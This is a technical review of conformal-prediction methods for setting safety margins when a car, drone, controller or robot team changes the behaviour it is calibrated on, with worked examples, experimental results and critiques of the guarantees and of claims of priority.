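Two methods from 2025 let engineers prepare for the round in which the car changes its driving most. Before the car adopts a new policy, the engineers calculate how much people's reaction could worsen the outcome, and they limit the change so that the guarantee still holds. The calculation needs a *sensitivity bound*, an assumed upper limit on how much the outcome can change per unit of change in the policy.

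### Lowering a threshold in safe steps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, consider decisions that depend on a single threshold λ, such as a bank's cut-off for approving loans. A higher threshold is more cautious, and at some known setting the loss is always zero. The bank starts there. In each round it uses the current threshold λ_old, records n outcomes, and evaluates every lower threshold λ by the formula

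V(λ) = L(λ) + c + τ(λ_old − λ).

L(λ) is the average loss λ would have had on the recorded outcomes, c is an allowance for sampling error, and the last term is an allowance for the reaction. The bank then adopts the lowest threshold for which V(λ) is at most the tolerated loss α.

The guard works if τ is at least as large as the sensitivity γ, which is the most that the average loss at any fixed threshold can change when the deployed threshold that people respond to moves by one unit. The true loss of the new threshold is then at most its loss under the old behaviour plus γ(λ_old − λ), and V(λ) already includes both. Li and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability δ among the largest possible number of rounds, so with probability at least 1−δ the loss stays within α in every round. The bank stops when the threshold barely changes between rounds. By then the loss is also close to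 α, so the final threshold is not needlessly cautious.

The same procedure can set a car's margin if the loss is 1 when a pedestrian leaves the margin and 0 otherwise. The theorem requires a continuous loss, so a steep ramp would have to replace the jump from 0 to 1. In the example where covering 90% of pedestrians takes T(r) = 1.0 − 0.25r metres, the sensitivity is 0.5 per metre. With a tolerated loss of 10% and no sampling error, each step can be at most 20 centimetres. The margin goes from 2 metres to 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.82 and 0.80, and coverage never falls below 90%. Sampling error makes the steps shorter. With 1,000 episodes per round and 95% confidence over 20 rounds, Hoeffding's inequality gives c = 5.8 percentage points, which limits each step to about 8 centimetres.

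Li and colleagues tested the method on public credit records with simulated reactions. The bank automatically approves an application if a model's predicted probability of default is at most 1 − λ, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The loss is 1 when an automatically approved applicant defaults. Applicants respond by lowering their predicted probability by 0.3 whenever this is enough to get them approved. The sample contains far more defaulters than usual (43%). The bank tolerates a loss of 30%, records 2,000 outcomes per round and asks for 90% confidence.

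The researchers calculated that γ was at most 1.38. With τ at or above that value, the procedure met its target, and with τ = 1 almost none of 1,000 repetitions failed. The failure rate exceeded the permitted 10% only once τ fell below some point between 0.5 and 0.2, so the calculated sensitivity was several times larger than this population required. A larger τ meant smaller steps and more rounds. The experiment used a normal approximation for the sampling error, although the paper also gives bounds that hold at any sample size.

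An institution may care more about its worst outcomes than the average. Li and colleagues extend the method to measures such as the average of the worst 10% of losses, but the guard then has to be ten times as strong for the same γ. In a second experiment, they needed 10,000 outcomes per round, because only 6.4% of applicants defaulted and the others provided no information about large losses.

They could calculate γ because they had programmed the reaction. For real applicants, they suggest estimating γ's likely range from knowledge of the field and choosing τ high enough.

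### From altered images to altered plans

Li and colleagues measure the reaction by its effect on the average loss. For a car and a pedestrian, one can also measure it in metres, as the distance a new plan could push the pedestrian off the old path. *Adversarially robust conformal prediction* turns such a distance into a margin.

The technique comes from image recognition, where an attacker may alter a picture slightly to fool a classifier. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary conformal prediction loses its coverage under such alterations, and proposed a modified threshold that restores it. The guarantee holds for every alteration up to a given size. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) contrasts this with a weaker guarantee that holds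 only when the alterations follow a particular distribution. Although pedestrians aren't trying to defeat the safety margin, the stronger guarantee suits them because engineers don't know how pedestrians' reactions are distributed.

Let S be the score of an episode under the old plan and S′ the score of the same episode under the new plan, with the same random draw ω. If the change of plan can raise a score by at most M, then S′ ≤ S + M, so S′ is at most q + M whenever S is at most q. Therefore, if the old margin q covers 90% of episodes under the old plan, q + M covers at least 90% under the new one.

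Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, write the proof in this form and let M depend on the calibration data. This dependence matters because the engineers choose the new plan after seeing those data. Such a choice can invalidate a guarantee based on weighted recordings or region-wise margins, but this one remains valid because the inequality holds for every episode and every possible new plan.

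### How far a new plan can move a pedestrian

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate M from the equations of motion. They imagine running an episode twice with the same starting positions and random intentions, but with plans whose control inputs differ by at most Δu at any step.

The car's two positions drift apart first. At each step their distance is at most L_Xx times the previous distance plus L_Xu times Δu, where the two constants limit how strongly the car's next state depends on its current state and its controls. Over T steps the distance can reach A_T · Δu, with

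A_T = L_Xu (1 + L_Xx + L_Xx² + … + L_Xx^(T−1)).

The pedestrian then reacts to a car in a different place with different controls. Three more constants limit how strongly the pedestrian's next state depends on their own current state (L_Yy), the car's state (L_Yx) and the car's controls (L_Yu). Adding up the effects in the same way shows that the pedestrian's two paths never differ by more than β_T · Δu, where

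β_T = (L_Yx · A_T + L_Yu)(1 + L_Yy + L_Yy² + … + L_Yy^(T−1)).

The score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths, so it can't change by more than the actual path does. The allowance M is therefore β_T times the largest difference between the two plans.

### A margin on both sides of the inequality

The method proceeds in rounds. (The paper calls each round an episode.) In round j, the car follows plan π_j, based on margin r_j, in n_j episodes. These give a calibrated margin q_j that is valid for π_j. The next margin has to satisfy

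r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + β_T · ‖π*(r_{j+1}) − π_j‖,

where π*(r) is the plan that the planner produces for margin r, and the double bars mean the largest difference in control inputs at any step. The new margin appears on both sides, since it determines the new plan, which determines how much margin people will need.

One solution is for the engineers to try margins between q_j and the largest one allowed, run the planner for each, and keep the smallest that satisfies the inequality. They can do this on a computer without driving, but every trial requires solving the planning problem again.

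The other solution is a formula. Suppose the plan changes by at most L_U per metre of margin. The product κ = β_T · L_U then limits how many metres people's deviations can change when the margin changes by one metre, and it is enough that

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ · |r_{j+1} − r_j|.

If people needed less than the current margin (q_j ≤ r_j), the margin shrinks, so the last term is κ(r_j − r_{j+1}). Solving for the smallest new margin gives

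r_{j+1} = (q_j + κ · r_j) / (1 + κ).

If people needed more (q_j > r_j), the margin grows and the solution is

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κ · r_j) / (1 − κ).

When the margin shrinks, the car moves it a fraction 1/(1+κ) of the way from its current value to the calibrated one. With κ = 0, the car uses the calibrated margin, which is plain recalibration.

In the running example, κ = 0.25 takes the margin from 2 metres to (0.5 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 0.8 metres. The car therefore reaches the fixed point in one step, with exactly 90% coverage, whereas plain recalibration cut the margin to 0.5 metres and covered 51%. The step is exact because 0.25 is the true slope of T and the reaction goes in the worst direction. But the proof requires a limit that holds for each person, and the most erratic pedestrian in the example changes by 0.278 metres per metre of margin. With κ = 0.278, the first step takes the margin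 to 0.83 metres and covers 94%.

Setting κ too high adds time, but coverage drops if it is too low. With κ = 0.5, the margins are 1.0, 0.83 and 0.81 metres, all of them safe. With κ = 0.1, the first step sets the margin to 0.64 metres, which covers only 68% of people.

The formula for a growing margin has to allow for the possibility that people also react badly to a more distant car. If the car already keeps a margin of 0.5 metres and the engineers measure a need for 0.875 metres, the formula gives 1.0 metre at κ = 0.25. That is more than necessary, because these pedestrians become calmer as the margin grows. At κ = 0.6 it gives 1.44 metres, and at κ = 1 or above it gives no answer, because each extra centimetre of margin could create a need for another.

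For each round, the resulting theorem guarantees, with confidence 1−δ over the episodes recorded under the old plan, that the new plan has coverage of at least 1−α. If the planner can find a path that respects the margin, the new plan is also safe with probability at least 1−α. The car has this guarantee before it drives the new plan, but the guarantee relies on β_T to account for everything that cannot be learned from the old data.

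### A car and one pedestrian

The researchers tested the method first on a simulated car and pedestrian over five seconds, in 50 steps. The pedestrian walks in a straight line at half a metre per second but also moves away from the car, at 0.5 metres per second when the car is 1 metre away and 0.2 when it is 2 metres away. Each round consisted of 1,000 episodes, with a coverage target of 90% and 95% confidence. The study compared five rules:

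| Rule | Recalibrates each round | Allows for the reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | yes | yes | margin near 0.78 m, coverage on target |
| Formula | yes | yes | margin near 0.78 m, coverage on target |
| Plain recalibration | yes | no | coverage near zero in early rounds, then recovers |
| First calibration kept | no | yes | margin near 0.54 m, coverage near zero |
| Calibrated without the car's influence | no | no | margin near 0.54 m, coverage near zero |

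The rule that kept its first calibration failed even though it used the correction. The correction allows only for the difference between two successive plans, so it shrinks as the margin settles, but by then the old data describe a plan the car stopped using several rounds ago. In the running example, holding the measured need at 0.5 metres with κ = 0.25 gives margins of 0.8, 0.56 and 0.51 metres. The first is safe, but the second covers only 59% of people. Each guarantee covers only one change of plan after the data are collected, so the engineers have to collect new data before changing the plan again.

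Coverage fell this far even though the margin was only 24 centimetres too small, because pedestrians' movements have little randomness and so the car pushed nearly all of them off the predicted path by a similar distance. The failures the paper describes are coverage failures, in which pedestrians leave the margin by backing away from the car.

### Six quadcopters

In the second study, the ego quadcopter has a learned policy for reaching its goal and a filter that changes the policy's commands as little as possible while keeping the quadcopter far enough from the predicted positions of the other five quadcopters. Each round had 200 episodes for calibration and 100 more for measuring the results, and the researchers set κ to 0.6.

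The margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 in the first step and was 1.02 metres by the fifth. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the measure of progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The margin stayed at 1.31 metres under the rules that calibrated only once. Those rules and plain recalibration both made less progress.

The reaction helped here. The formula never sets the new margin below the latest calibrated one, so the calibrated margin must have fallen from 1.31 metres to at most 1.02. As the quadcopter's margin shrank and its path became straighter, the other agents evidently strayed less from their predicted paths.

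All four rules in this study, including plain recalibration, completed every episode without a collision, defined as coming within 11.5 centimetres. The smallest reported margin was almost nine times that distance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the correction makes a robot safer, though it does show that the correction need not stop the robot from becoming more efficient.

The researchers computed a margin for each of the five neighbours and used the largest, "so that safety holds simultaneously for all agents", but this step gives a weaker guarantee than that. If each neighbour stays within the margin 90% of the time, all five together may do so in as few as 50% of episodes. Using the largest deviation among the five as the score, as Lindemann and colleagues had done for groups of pedestrians, would close this gap. The gap probably did no harm in the experiment, because the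 correction for small samples had already pushed each margin to the 98.7% quantile. At that level, the five neighbours' separate risks of exceeding the margin add up to about 7%.

### The sensitivity bound in numbers

The transferred guarantee depends on β_T, and the formula for β_T can give enormous values. The car-and-pedestrian study can serve as an example because the paper states its equations in full. Changing the car's velocity by 1 metre per second for all 50 steps moves it by up to 5 metres, so A_T is 5. As long as the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 metres apart, L_Yx is 0.076 and L_Yy is 1.076. L_Yy exceeds 1 because the car causes two pedestrians who start slightly to either side of its path to move further apart.

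1.076 raised to the 50th power is about 39, and β_T is about 190. The bound therefore allows a change of 1 metre per second in the car's velocity to displace the pedestrian by about 190 metres in five seconds. In the simulation, the car never pushes the pedestrian faster than 1 metre per second, so the pedestrian's two paths can't end up more than 10 metres apart. The bound is 6.7 metres for a horizon of two seconds and over 15 kilometres for ten seconds.

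The formula for the next margin cannot be used with such a value. If the margin grows by 1 metre and the car has no room to spare, the car must be 1 metre farther away at the closest point, which takes a velocity change of at least 0.2 metres per second over five seconds. L_U is then at least 0.2 and κ at least 38. Shrinking the margin would still be safe, because the inequality for that case has a solution for every κ, but the car would close only one thirty-ninth of the gap per round. The inequality for a growing margin would have no solution.

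Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that β_T grows exponentially with the horizon and can be far too conservative. In practice, they suggest estimating it by running the system at several margins and taking the steepest change between any two. Under mild conditions this estimate is an upper bound with a known confidence, though using it slightly weakens the final guarantee. The method requires driving at small margins before anyone knows whether they are safe. This is harmless in a simulator, but the guarantee then depends on simulated people reacting at least as strongly as real ones. On a street, the engineers could estimate the slope only at margins they already consider safe and would have to assume that it is no steeper at smaller margins.

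The limit on how fast the plan changes, L_U, raises a similar difficulty. The paper proves that this limit exists when the planning problem is convex and has a single well-behaved solution. These conditions exclude a planner that may switch from passing on one side of a pedestrian to the other when the margin changes by a centimetre. The search handles such a switch better because it compares the actual plans. If the new plan is very different, the inequality fails and the car keeps a larger margin.

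### People who change their minds

Abrupt choices are as much of a problem here as they are for Wang and colleagues' smoothness assumption. A pedestrian might cross in front of a car moving slower than 3 metres per second but wait for a faster one. Plans at 2.99 and 3.01 metres per second would then leave the pedestrian in positions several metres apart, so no finite β_T covers this pedestrian.

The guard used by Li and colleagues can handle such decisions. Suppose each pedestrian crosses if the car's margin is above a personal limit and otherwise waits, and these limits are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Reducing the margin by 1 centimetre changes the behaviour of 1% of people, so the average loss changes by at most one percentage point, however much each person's behaviour changes. Their credit experiment works the same way, since each applicant's predicted probability jumps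 by 0.3 but few applicants are near the cut-off. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove a related result for repeated retraining. If the deployed model is within a distance ε of the stable one, a margin calibrated on the deployed model's data loses at most L · ε of coverage when the stable model replaces it. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a 90% guarantee drops to 85%.

Measuring the reaction by the share of people affected can require more steps to change the policy. In the running example, the guard in metres allows the car to go from 2 metres to 0.8 in one step, while the guard on the average loss needs seven. Counting metres is less restrictive when nearly everyone moves a little, and counting people is less restrictive when a few people move a lot. The margin formula from *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, which lets a small share of scores change arbitrarily and the rest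 by a limited distance, could combine the two, but the engineers would then have to justify two limits instead of one.

### One plan, repeated a thousand times

The proof compares plans that the car fixes before it sets off. The car doesn't brake when it sees the pedestrian stray from the predicted path, and the prediction isn't updated along the way. This makes the comparison simple, but a real car replans many times a second. The quadcopter's filter computes commands during the flight, but it uses only the quadcopter's own state and the others' predicted positions, so it doesn't respond to what they actually do. Controllers that use feedback need a different sensitivity analysis, which the next section describes.

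Within a round, all episodes also repeat the same plan in the same situation. Twenty rounds of 1,000 episodes would require 20,000 encounters that start the same way. Engineers could easily arrange this in a simulator, but it would be impossible on a street. To cover many starting situations, they would have to include the situation in the random draw ω and limit the change in the plan for all situations at once.

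The guarantee also requires that people not learn between rounds, because the sensitivity bound compares two plans driven among the same people and has no term for changes in the people themselves.

The assumption that the engineers know a safe starting margin is easier to defend, because they can test it. If nobody leaves that margin in 29 independent episodes, coverage is at least 90% with 95% confidence. But a margin that large may leave the planner without a feasible plan. Li and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the loss at their starting threshold is exactly zero. A bank can meet this condition by making no automatic approvals.

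### What 95% confidence costs

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margin converges to a fixed point if κ is below 1/3. The limit comes from the case where the margin grows, when one round can multiply its distance from the fixed point by up to 2κ/(1−κ). This factor is 1 at κ = 1/3 and 3 at κ = 0.6, the value in the quadcopter study. The quadcopters' margin still settled, but the theorem doesn't cover κ = 0.6. When the margin shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1+κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1. The guarantee is also less precise near the limit. A lasting calibration error of 1 centimetre can leave the margin 4 centimetres from the fixed point at κ = 0.25 and 25 centimetres from it at κ = 0.32.

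The safety guarantee requires a conservative quantile, but not convergence. The method uses Vovk's simpler correction. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, that correction requires roughly the 94% quantile with 1,000 episodes and the 98.7% quantile with 200. Cherenson and Panagou instead use the exact binomial rule, which allows a lower quantile.

The confidence also applies to each round separately. As with the 20 candidate policies tested by counting failures, the permitted chances of failure add up, so 20 rounds at 5% each leave no guarantee that all of them are safe. Engineers who want 95% confidence across all 20 rounds can require 99.75% in each, much as Li and colleagues do. The table shows the rank, counting from the smallest, of the calibration score that becomes the margin.

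| Episodes per round | Confidence per round | Simple correction | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 198th | 188th |
| 1,000 | 95% | 939th | 916th |
| 200 | 99.75% | no finite margin | 192nd |
| 1,000 | 99.75% | 955th | 927th |

With the exact rule, 200 episodes per round are enough to protect a series of 20 rounds, but with the simple correction they are too few. The extra caution has a modest effect on driving. In the running example, the final margin at 95% confidence would be about 0.83 metres with 1,000 episodes and 0.86 with 200, instead of 0.80.

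### Who was first

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues presented the method at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026. They claim the "first results that provide valid safety guarantees in such interactive settings", which is too broad given two earlier papers that they do not cite.

Li and colleagues published performative risk control in May 2025, six months before the planning method appeared. Their method combines new data in every round, an allowance for sampling error and a guard proportional to the size of the step, and it guarantees that every deployed threshold is safe. Their claim to be the first to study rigorous risk control when predictions affect outcomes is therefore the better founded of the two. But their method adjusts one threshold and involves no planner or moving agents, so it offers no way to work out how a change in a car's path affects a pedestrian's.

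The 2024 method MA-COPP already covered the paths of interacting agents under a new policy, without assuming any limit on how strongly they react. However, the new policy must overlap with the old one and be chosen beforehand. Prinster and colleagues allow the policy to be chosen using the data, but their paper appeared after the planning method.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues added a planner that chooses its margin and its path together, with a safety guarantee for each new path before other agents encounter it, even when the old policy was deterministic. A follow-up by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, cites performative risk control and claims priority only for two families of feedback controllers.

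## Feedback controllers and robot teams, 2026

A safety margin can change the errors it is meant to cover, even when no other agents are present. For example, the controller of a drone flying alone between pillars relies on an inexact model of how the drone responds to commands, so it allows for errors up to a certain size, called the margin. A larger margin makes the drone brake earlier and turn wider, and the model's errors are different at those speeds and positions. Engineers who measure the errors, set the margin and fly again therefore face the same circular problem as those who calibrate a car on pedestrians who react to it.

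### A margin for model error

A *control barrier function* h measures how far a system is inside its safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. The controller must not let h fall faster than γh per second, so the system slows down as it approaches the edge and never crosses it. The true motion is the model's prediction f̂(x, u) plus an unknown error ε(x, u), where x is the state and u the command. If the error is never larger than r, it is enough that

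∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) ≥ −γh(x) + ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

The left side is the predicted rate of change of h, and the last term covers an error in the worst direction. For a drone that controls its speed directly, h can be the distance to a wall. With γ = 0.5 per second and no margin, the drone may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from 3 metres away. A margin of 0.4 metres per second lowers that limit to 1.1 metres per second and requires the drone to stop 0.8 metres from the wall.

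A *control Lyapunov function* V does the same job for stability. It is zero at the desired state, such as a pendulum balanced upright, and positive everywhere else. The controller must make it shrink by at least cV per second:

∇V(x) · f̂(x, u) ≤ −cV(x) − ‖∇V(x)‖ r.

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, choose r by conformal prediction. Each run's score is its largest model error at any moment, and r is the conformal quantile of the scores from recorded runs. Their proof assumes that the recorded scores and the new run's score are exchangeable. But engineers record the runs before they know r, so those runs cannot have used the controller that depends on r. Hsu and Tsukamoto mention that a weighted version would relax the assumption but leave a gap in coverage that grows with the distribution shift.

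### Safe data, unsafe controller

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong in their June 2026 paper on barrier and Lyapunov controllers. The state in their example is a single number x, which must not fall below 0. In the model, x changes at the rate u, but it actually changes at the rate −(1+x)u, in the opposite direction.

The engineers record two-second runs from starting values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a constant command of u = −0.3. The model predicts that x will fall, but x rises, so every run is safe. The model error has size 0.3(2+x), which is largest at the end of each run. The scores lie between 0.85 and 1.39, and their 90% quantile is 1.34.

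With this margin and γ = 0.5, the barrier condition becomes u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The controller would otherwise use u = −0.3, so it now chooses u = 1.34 − 0.5x. This input is meant to push x up but pushes it down. Every run leaves the safe region within 0.63 seconds. The model error reaches about 2.7, twice the margin, so coverage falls from 90% to zero.

The same controller would have kept every run safe with no margin, because its command would never have been positive inside the safe region. Recalibrating would make matters worse, because around a margin of 1.34, each extra unit of margin adds at least two units of error, so the margin would more than double in every round.

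A model that gets the direction of every command wrong is an extreme case, and engineers would probably notice the error in the recordings. The example violates the exchangeability assumption of Hsu and Tsukamoto's theorem, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. But it shows that safe recordings are no evidence that the assumption holds. Engineers who don't want to rely on the assumption can still test the finished controller on new runs, as with any fixed policy.

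### A budget for the shift

To get a guarantee before the new controller runs, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues adapt the method they used for a car among pedestrians. They compare two runs from the same starting state, one under the old controller and one under the new. As before, a margin of q + M is enough for the new controller. Here q is the calibrated margin for the old controller, and M, the *distribution shift budget*, is the most that changing the controller can raise the largest model error.

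In the car's case, M depended on the largest difference between two fixed plans at any time step. A feedback controller has no fixed plan, because its command depends on the state. Once two runs have drifted apart, even identical controllers would give different commands. The budget therefore uses the largest difference between the two controllers at any state x that the system could reach:

M = β_T · max over x of ‖π_new(x) − π_old(x)‖.

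The factor β_T must also allow for the way the controllers amplify a drift. Let L_x and L_u limit how strongly the true motion depends on the state and the command, let L_εx and L_εu do the same for the model error, and let L_π limit how steeply the command changes with the state. With Λ = L_x + L_u L_π and a horizon of T seconds,

β_T = L_εu + (L_εx + L_εu L_π) · (L_u/Λ) · (e^(ΛT) − 1).

The first term is the immediate effect of a different command, and the rest is the effect of the runs drifting apart. If all five constants are 1 and the horizon is five seconds, β_T is about 22,000.

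Much of this size arises because the formula doesn't account for how feedback can bring runs closer together. If x changes at the rate u and the command is u = −2x, two runs that start apart converge, but the formula treats them as separating exponentially. As with the car, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β_T from data instead.

The update rules are the same as for the car, but κ now bounds how much the model error changes per unit of margin. The formula works only for κ below 1. In the one-dimensional example κ is at least 2, so the formula would not have fixed that controller.

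With confidence 1−δ over the recorded runs, the new controller keeps the system in its safe region for the whole horizon with probability at least 1−α. The Lyapunov version gives the same kind of guarantee that the system approaches the desired state at the specified rate. The controller must be able to satisfy its inequality, with the new margin, at every state. Starting states can differ from run to run as long as their distribution stays the same, so engineers no longer have to repeat one situation a thousand times. They also no longer need a safe margin to begin with, as they did for the car, but without one the first batch of runs has no guarantee.

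### A pendulum, a maze and a quadcopter

The researchers tried the method on three simulated systems. The first is a pendulum from Hsu and Tsukamoto's paper, with a cruder learned model. The second is a point that moves through a maze of 17 round obstacles, with model error that grows near each one. Both studies aimed for 90% coverage and recorded 200 runs per round for calibration. The table gives the results of the last round.

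| System | Rule | Margin | Coverage | Stable or safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No margin | 0 | 0% | 36% |
| Pendulum | Calibrated once | 0.5271 | 98% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Recalibrated | 0.5272 | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Recalibrated, with shift budget | 0.5282 | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | No margin | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Maze | Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Maze | Recalibrated | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
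| Maze | Recalibrated, with shift budget | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The pendulum's errors hardly depend on the margin, so one calibration is enough. In the maze, a 6% smaller margin lowers coverage by 33 percentage points, because most runs have nearly the same largest error. The small-sample correction puts the recalibrated margin at the 98.7% quantile, so coverage of 87.2% suggests that this margin was still changing after 20 rounds.

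The loss of coverage in the maze caused no collisions. The barrier condition allows for an error that points straight at an obstacle, and most errors probably point elsewhere. These two studies therefore show that a margin is necessary and that the shift budget protects coverage, but they do not show that the budget makes the system safer.

The third system is a quadcopter that has to fly along a corridor between columns 2 metres in radius. A larger margin makes the model less accurate here, because the quadcopter keeps stopping where the margin leaves no room, and the model ignores damping, which matters during such sharp changes of speed. With the initial margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to fly around the whole course. With the margin of 0.671 from a single calibration, it entered the course and got stuck. Repeated updates reduced the margin enough for the quadcopter to fly through consistently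 while keeping the required distance.

Reducing the margin is safe even without a budget when errors shrink along with it, as they did here. The benefit came from collecting new data in every round. The researchers set κ to 0.8 for the pendulum, 0.3 for the maze and 0.6 for the quadcopter. They list these values among the experiments' settings and do not derive them from the equations of motion.

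### One score per mission

In a team of robots, each robot's margin also changes the errors of the others. In a November 2026 paper, Cherenson and Panagou calibrate such teams with a method they call *multi-agent interactive conformal prediction* (MA-ICP). Each class of robot, such as ground or aerial, has its own margin.

Robots on the same mission face the same wind and obstacles and are affected by one another's mistakes, so their errors are not independent. MA-ICP therefore reduces each mission to one score per class of robot. The engineers decide how many robots in the class may have errors larger than the margin. If they allow one of five to do so, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' errors, and a margin at least that large covers at least four robots. Three hundred missions count as 300 data points, however many robots took part.

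The choice affects the guarantee for an individual robot. With 90% coverage and one permitted failure among five, a robot picked at random has at least a 72% chance (0.9 × 4/5) of staying within its margin.

The robots can calculate the scores and quantiles by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. A final check ensures that the calculated quantile is never below the true one, even if the robots stop before their estimates agree. In a test with 40 robots and 200 scores, it was valid after 25, 100 and 1,000 rounds of messages, though stopping early generally made it larger than necessary.

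### When sensitivities exceed 1

Each class c has a sensitivity κ_c, which limits how much its mission score can rise when any of the margins change. If **r** is the list of all the margins, then

new score of class c ≤ old score of class c + κ_c · ‖**r**_new − **r**_old‖.

The new margins must satisfy q_c + κ_c · ‖**r**_new − **r**_old‖ ≤ r_c for every class, where q_c is the calibrated margin and r_c is the new one. The robots choose the smallest margins that meet these conditions, with a penalty for large changes. If no margins meet the conditions, the team returns to a set of cautious margins that the engineers already know to be safe.

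This fallback keeps the update valid when κ_c is above 1. Suppose an aerial robot has a margin of 1.40 metres per second squared, recent missions required only 1.00, and κ is 10.3. If the other class doesn't change, the margin can fall to (1.00 + 10.3 × 1.40)/11.3 = 1.36, so the team can lower it, but only slowly. If recent missions instead required 1.45, no larger margin would be enough, because each increase could raise the required margin by ten times as much. The team then returns to the cautious margins.

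One class of robots can also slow changes to the other classes' margins. If the ground robots' margin is only 0.02 above its calibrated value and their κ is 9.4, the aerial robots' margin can change by only about 0.002 in that round, because a larger change might make the ground robots' errors exceed their margin.

The guarantee again applies to each round, with a confidence level chosen for each class. The formation and tracking studies below used 90% coverage and 90% confidence for both classes. By the union bound, there is 80% confidence for a single update that both classes meet their requirements in at least 80% of missions.

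### Payload, formation and tracking

In the first of three simulated studies, three light-lift and three heavy-lift drones carry a load together. They divide the required force by exchanging messages five times every tenth of a second. Each drone produces a force that differs from its command by an unknown amount. A larger margin for either class of drone changes how much of the load that class carries, which changes the force errors of the whole team.

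Cherenson and Panagou derive the sensitivities here by following a change in the margins through the five exchanges and then through 100 time steps, using the controllers' equations and known limits on the force errors. For example, the part of the error proportional to a drone's own command is at most 8% of that command for light drones and 25% for heavy ones. The results are κ = 0.106 for the light class and 0.324 for the heavy one. These are small because the calculation accounts for the drones' control pulling them back towards their positions, which the exponential formula for β_T ignores. They also simulated pairs of missions with identical random draws and different margins, and every measured sensitivity was below the derived limit.

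After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.93% for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. The light drones' margin fell from 1.5 newtons to 0.159, while the heavy drones' margin barely changed, from 1.5 to 1.481. The study compares these margins only with having no margin, which covered no missions because the force never exactly matches the command. With the margins, the largest position error fell on average from 10.5 centimetres to 7.7, but the typical error rose slightly, from 5.3 to 5.6.

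The formation study tests the correction itself. Teams of three ground robots and three aerial ones hold a circle 4 metres in radius while moving past six obstacles. Each robot estimates the circle's centre from its neighbours' estimates, so a robot that swerves shifts the estimates of the others. Barrier functions keep the robots away from obstacles, with a margin for errors in the predicted acceleration. The paper gives sensitivities of 9.4 for ground robots and 10.3 for aerial ones, but these are not derived, unlike the payload sensitivities.

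MA-ICP lowered both margins over ten updates and kept coverage above 90% for both classes. When the researchers left out the correction for the shift by setting the sensitivities to zero, coverage fell below the target and more robots collided with obstacles after the first update. Leaving it out had not reduced safety in the maze or among the six quadcopters. Keeping the margins from the first calibration did substantially worse than leaving out the correction.

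Another version calibrated each robot on its own, using the update rule from the June paper. Its coverage for aerial robots was below 90% from the sixth round on. Cherenson and Panagou attribute this to the coupling between robots, but this version also targeted 90% for each aerial robot separately, while a mission counts as covered only if all three stay within their margins. Three separate 90% guarantees ensure only 70% coverage for all three together, even if no robot affects another. The ground robots, one of which was allowed to fail, did not have this problem.

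In the tracking study, five ground robots and five aerial robots estimate the position of a moving target. The robots follow fixed routes and the target ignores them, so the margins don't change how anything moves. A larger margin for one class of robots gives that class's measurements less weight in the shared estimate, which changes the errors of both classes. Even this effect was enough to change coverage, which stayed above 90% with MA-ICP but did not consistently do so when the researchers ignored the shift.

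### Known and unknown responders

Some of this applies to a car among pedestrians. People who cross together influence one another, so engineers should count each crossing, rather than each person, as one data point, as MA-ICP does with missions. The fallback to cautious margins is also useful because it allows updates when people may react strongly, provided engineers have tested those margins and the car can still find a path with them.

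The sensitivities in the payload study could be derived because the engineers had written the controllers and knew the limits of the hardware, and they could be checked because a simulator can run the same mission twice with the same random draws. Neither is possible with real pedestrians. Engineers can derive how far a new plan moves the car, which is one factor in the sensitivity bound by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, but they have to assume or estimate how strongly the pedestrian responds to that movement.

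Robots are also easier to test than pedestrians, and their responses are easier to keep constant. Engineers can measure how a drone team responds to small margins in an empty hall, where a failure damages only equipment. The response stays the same until someone changes the software or a part wears out. Tests near pedestrians put people at risk, and pedestrians may respond differently as they get used to the car.
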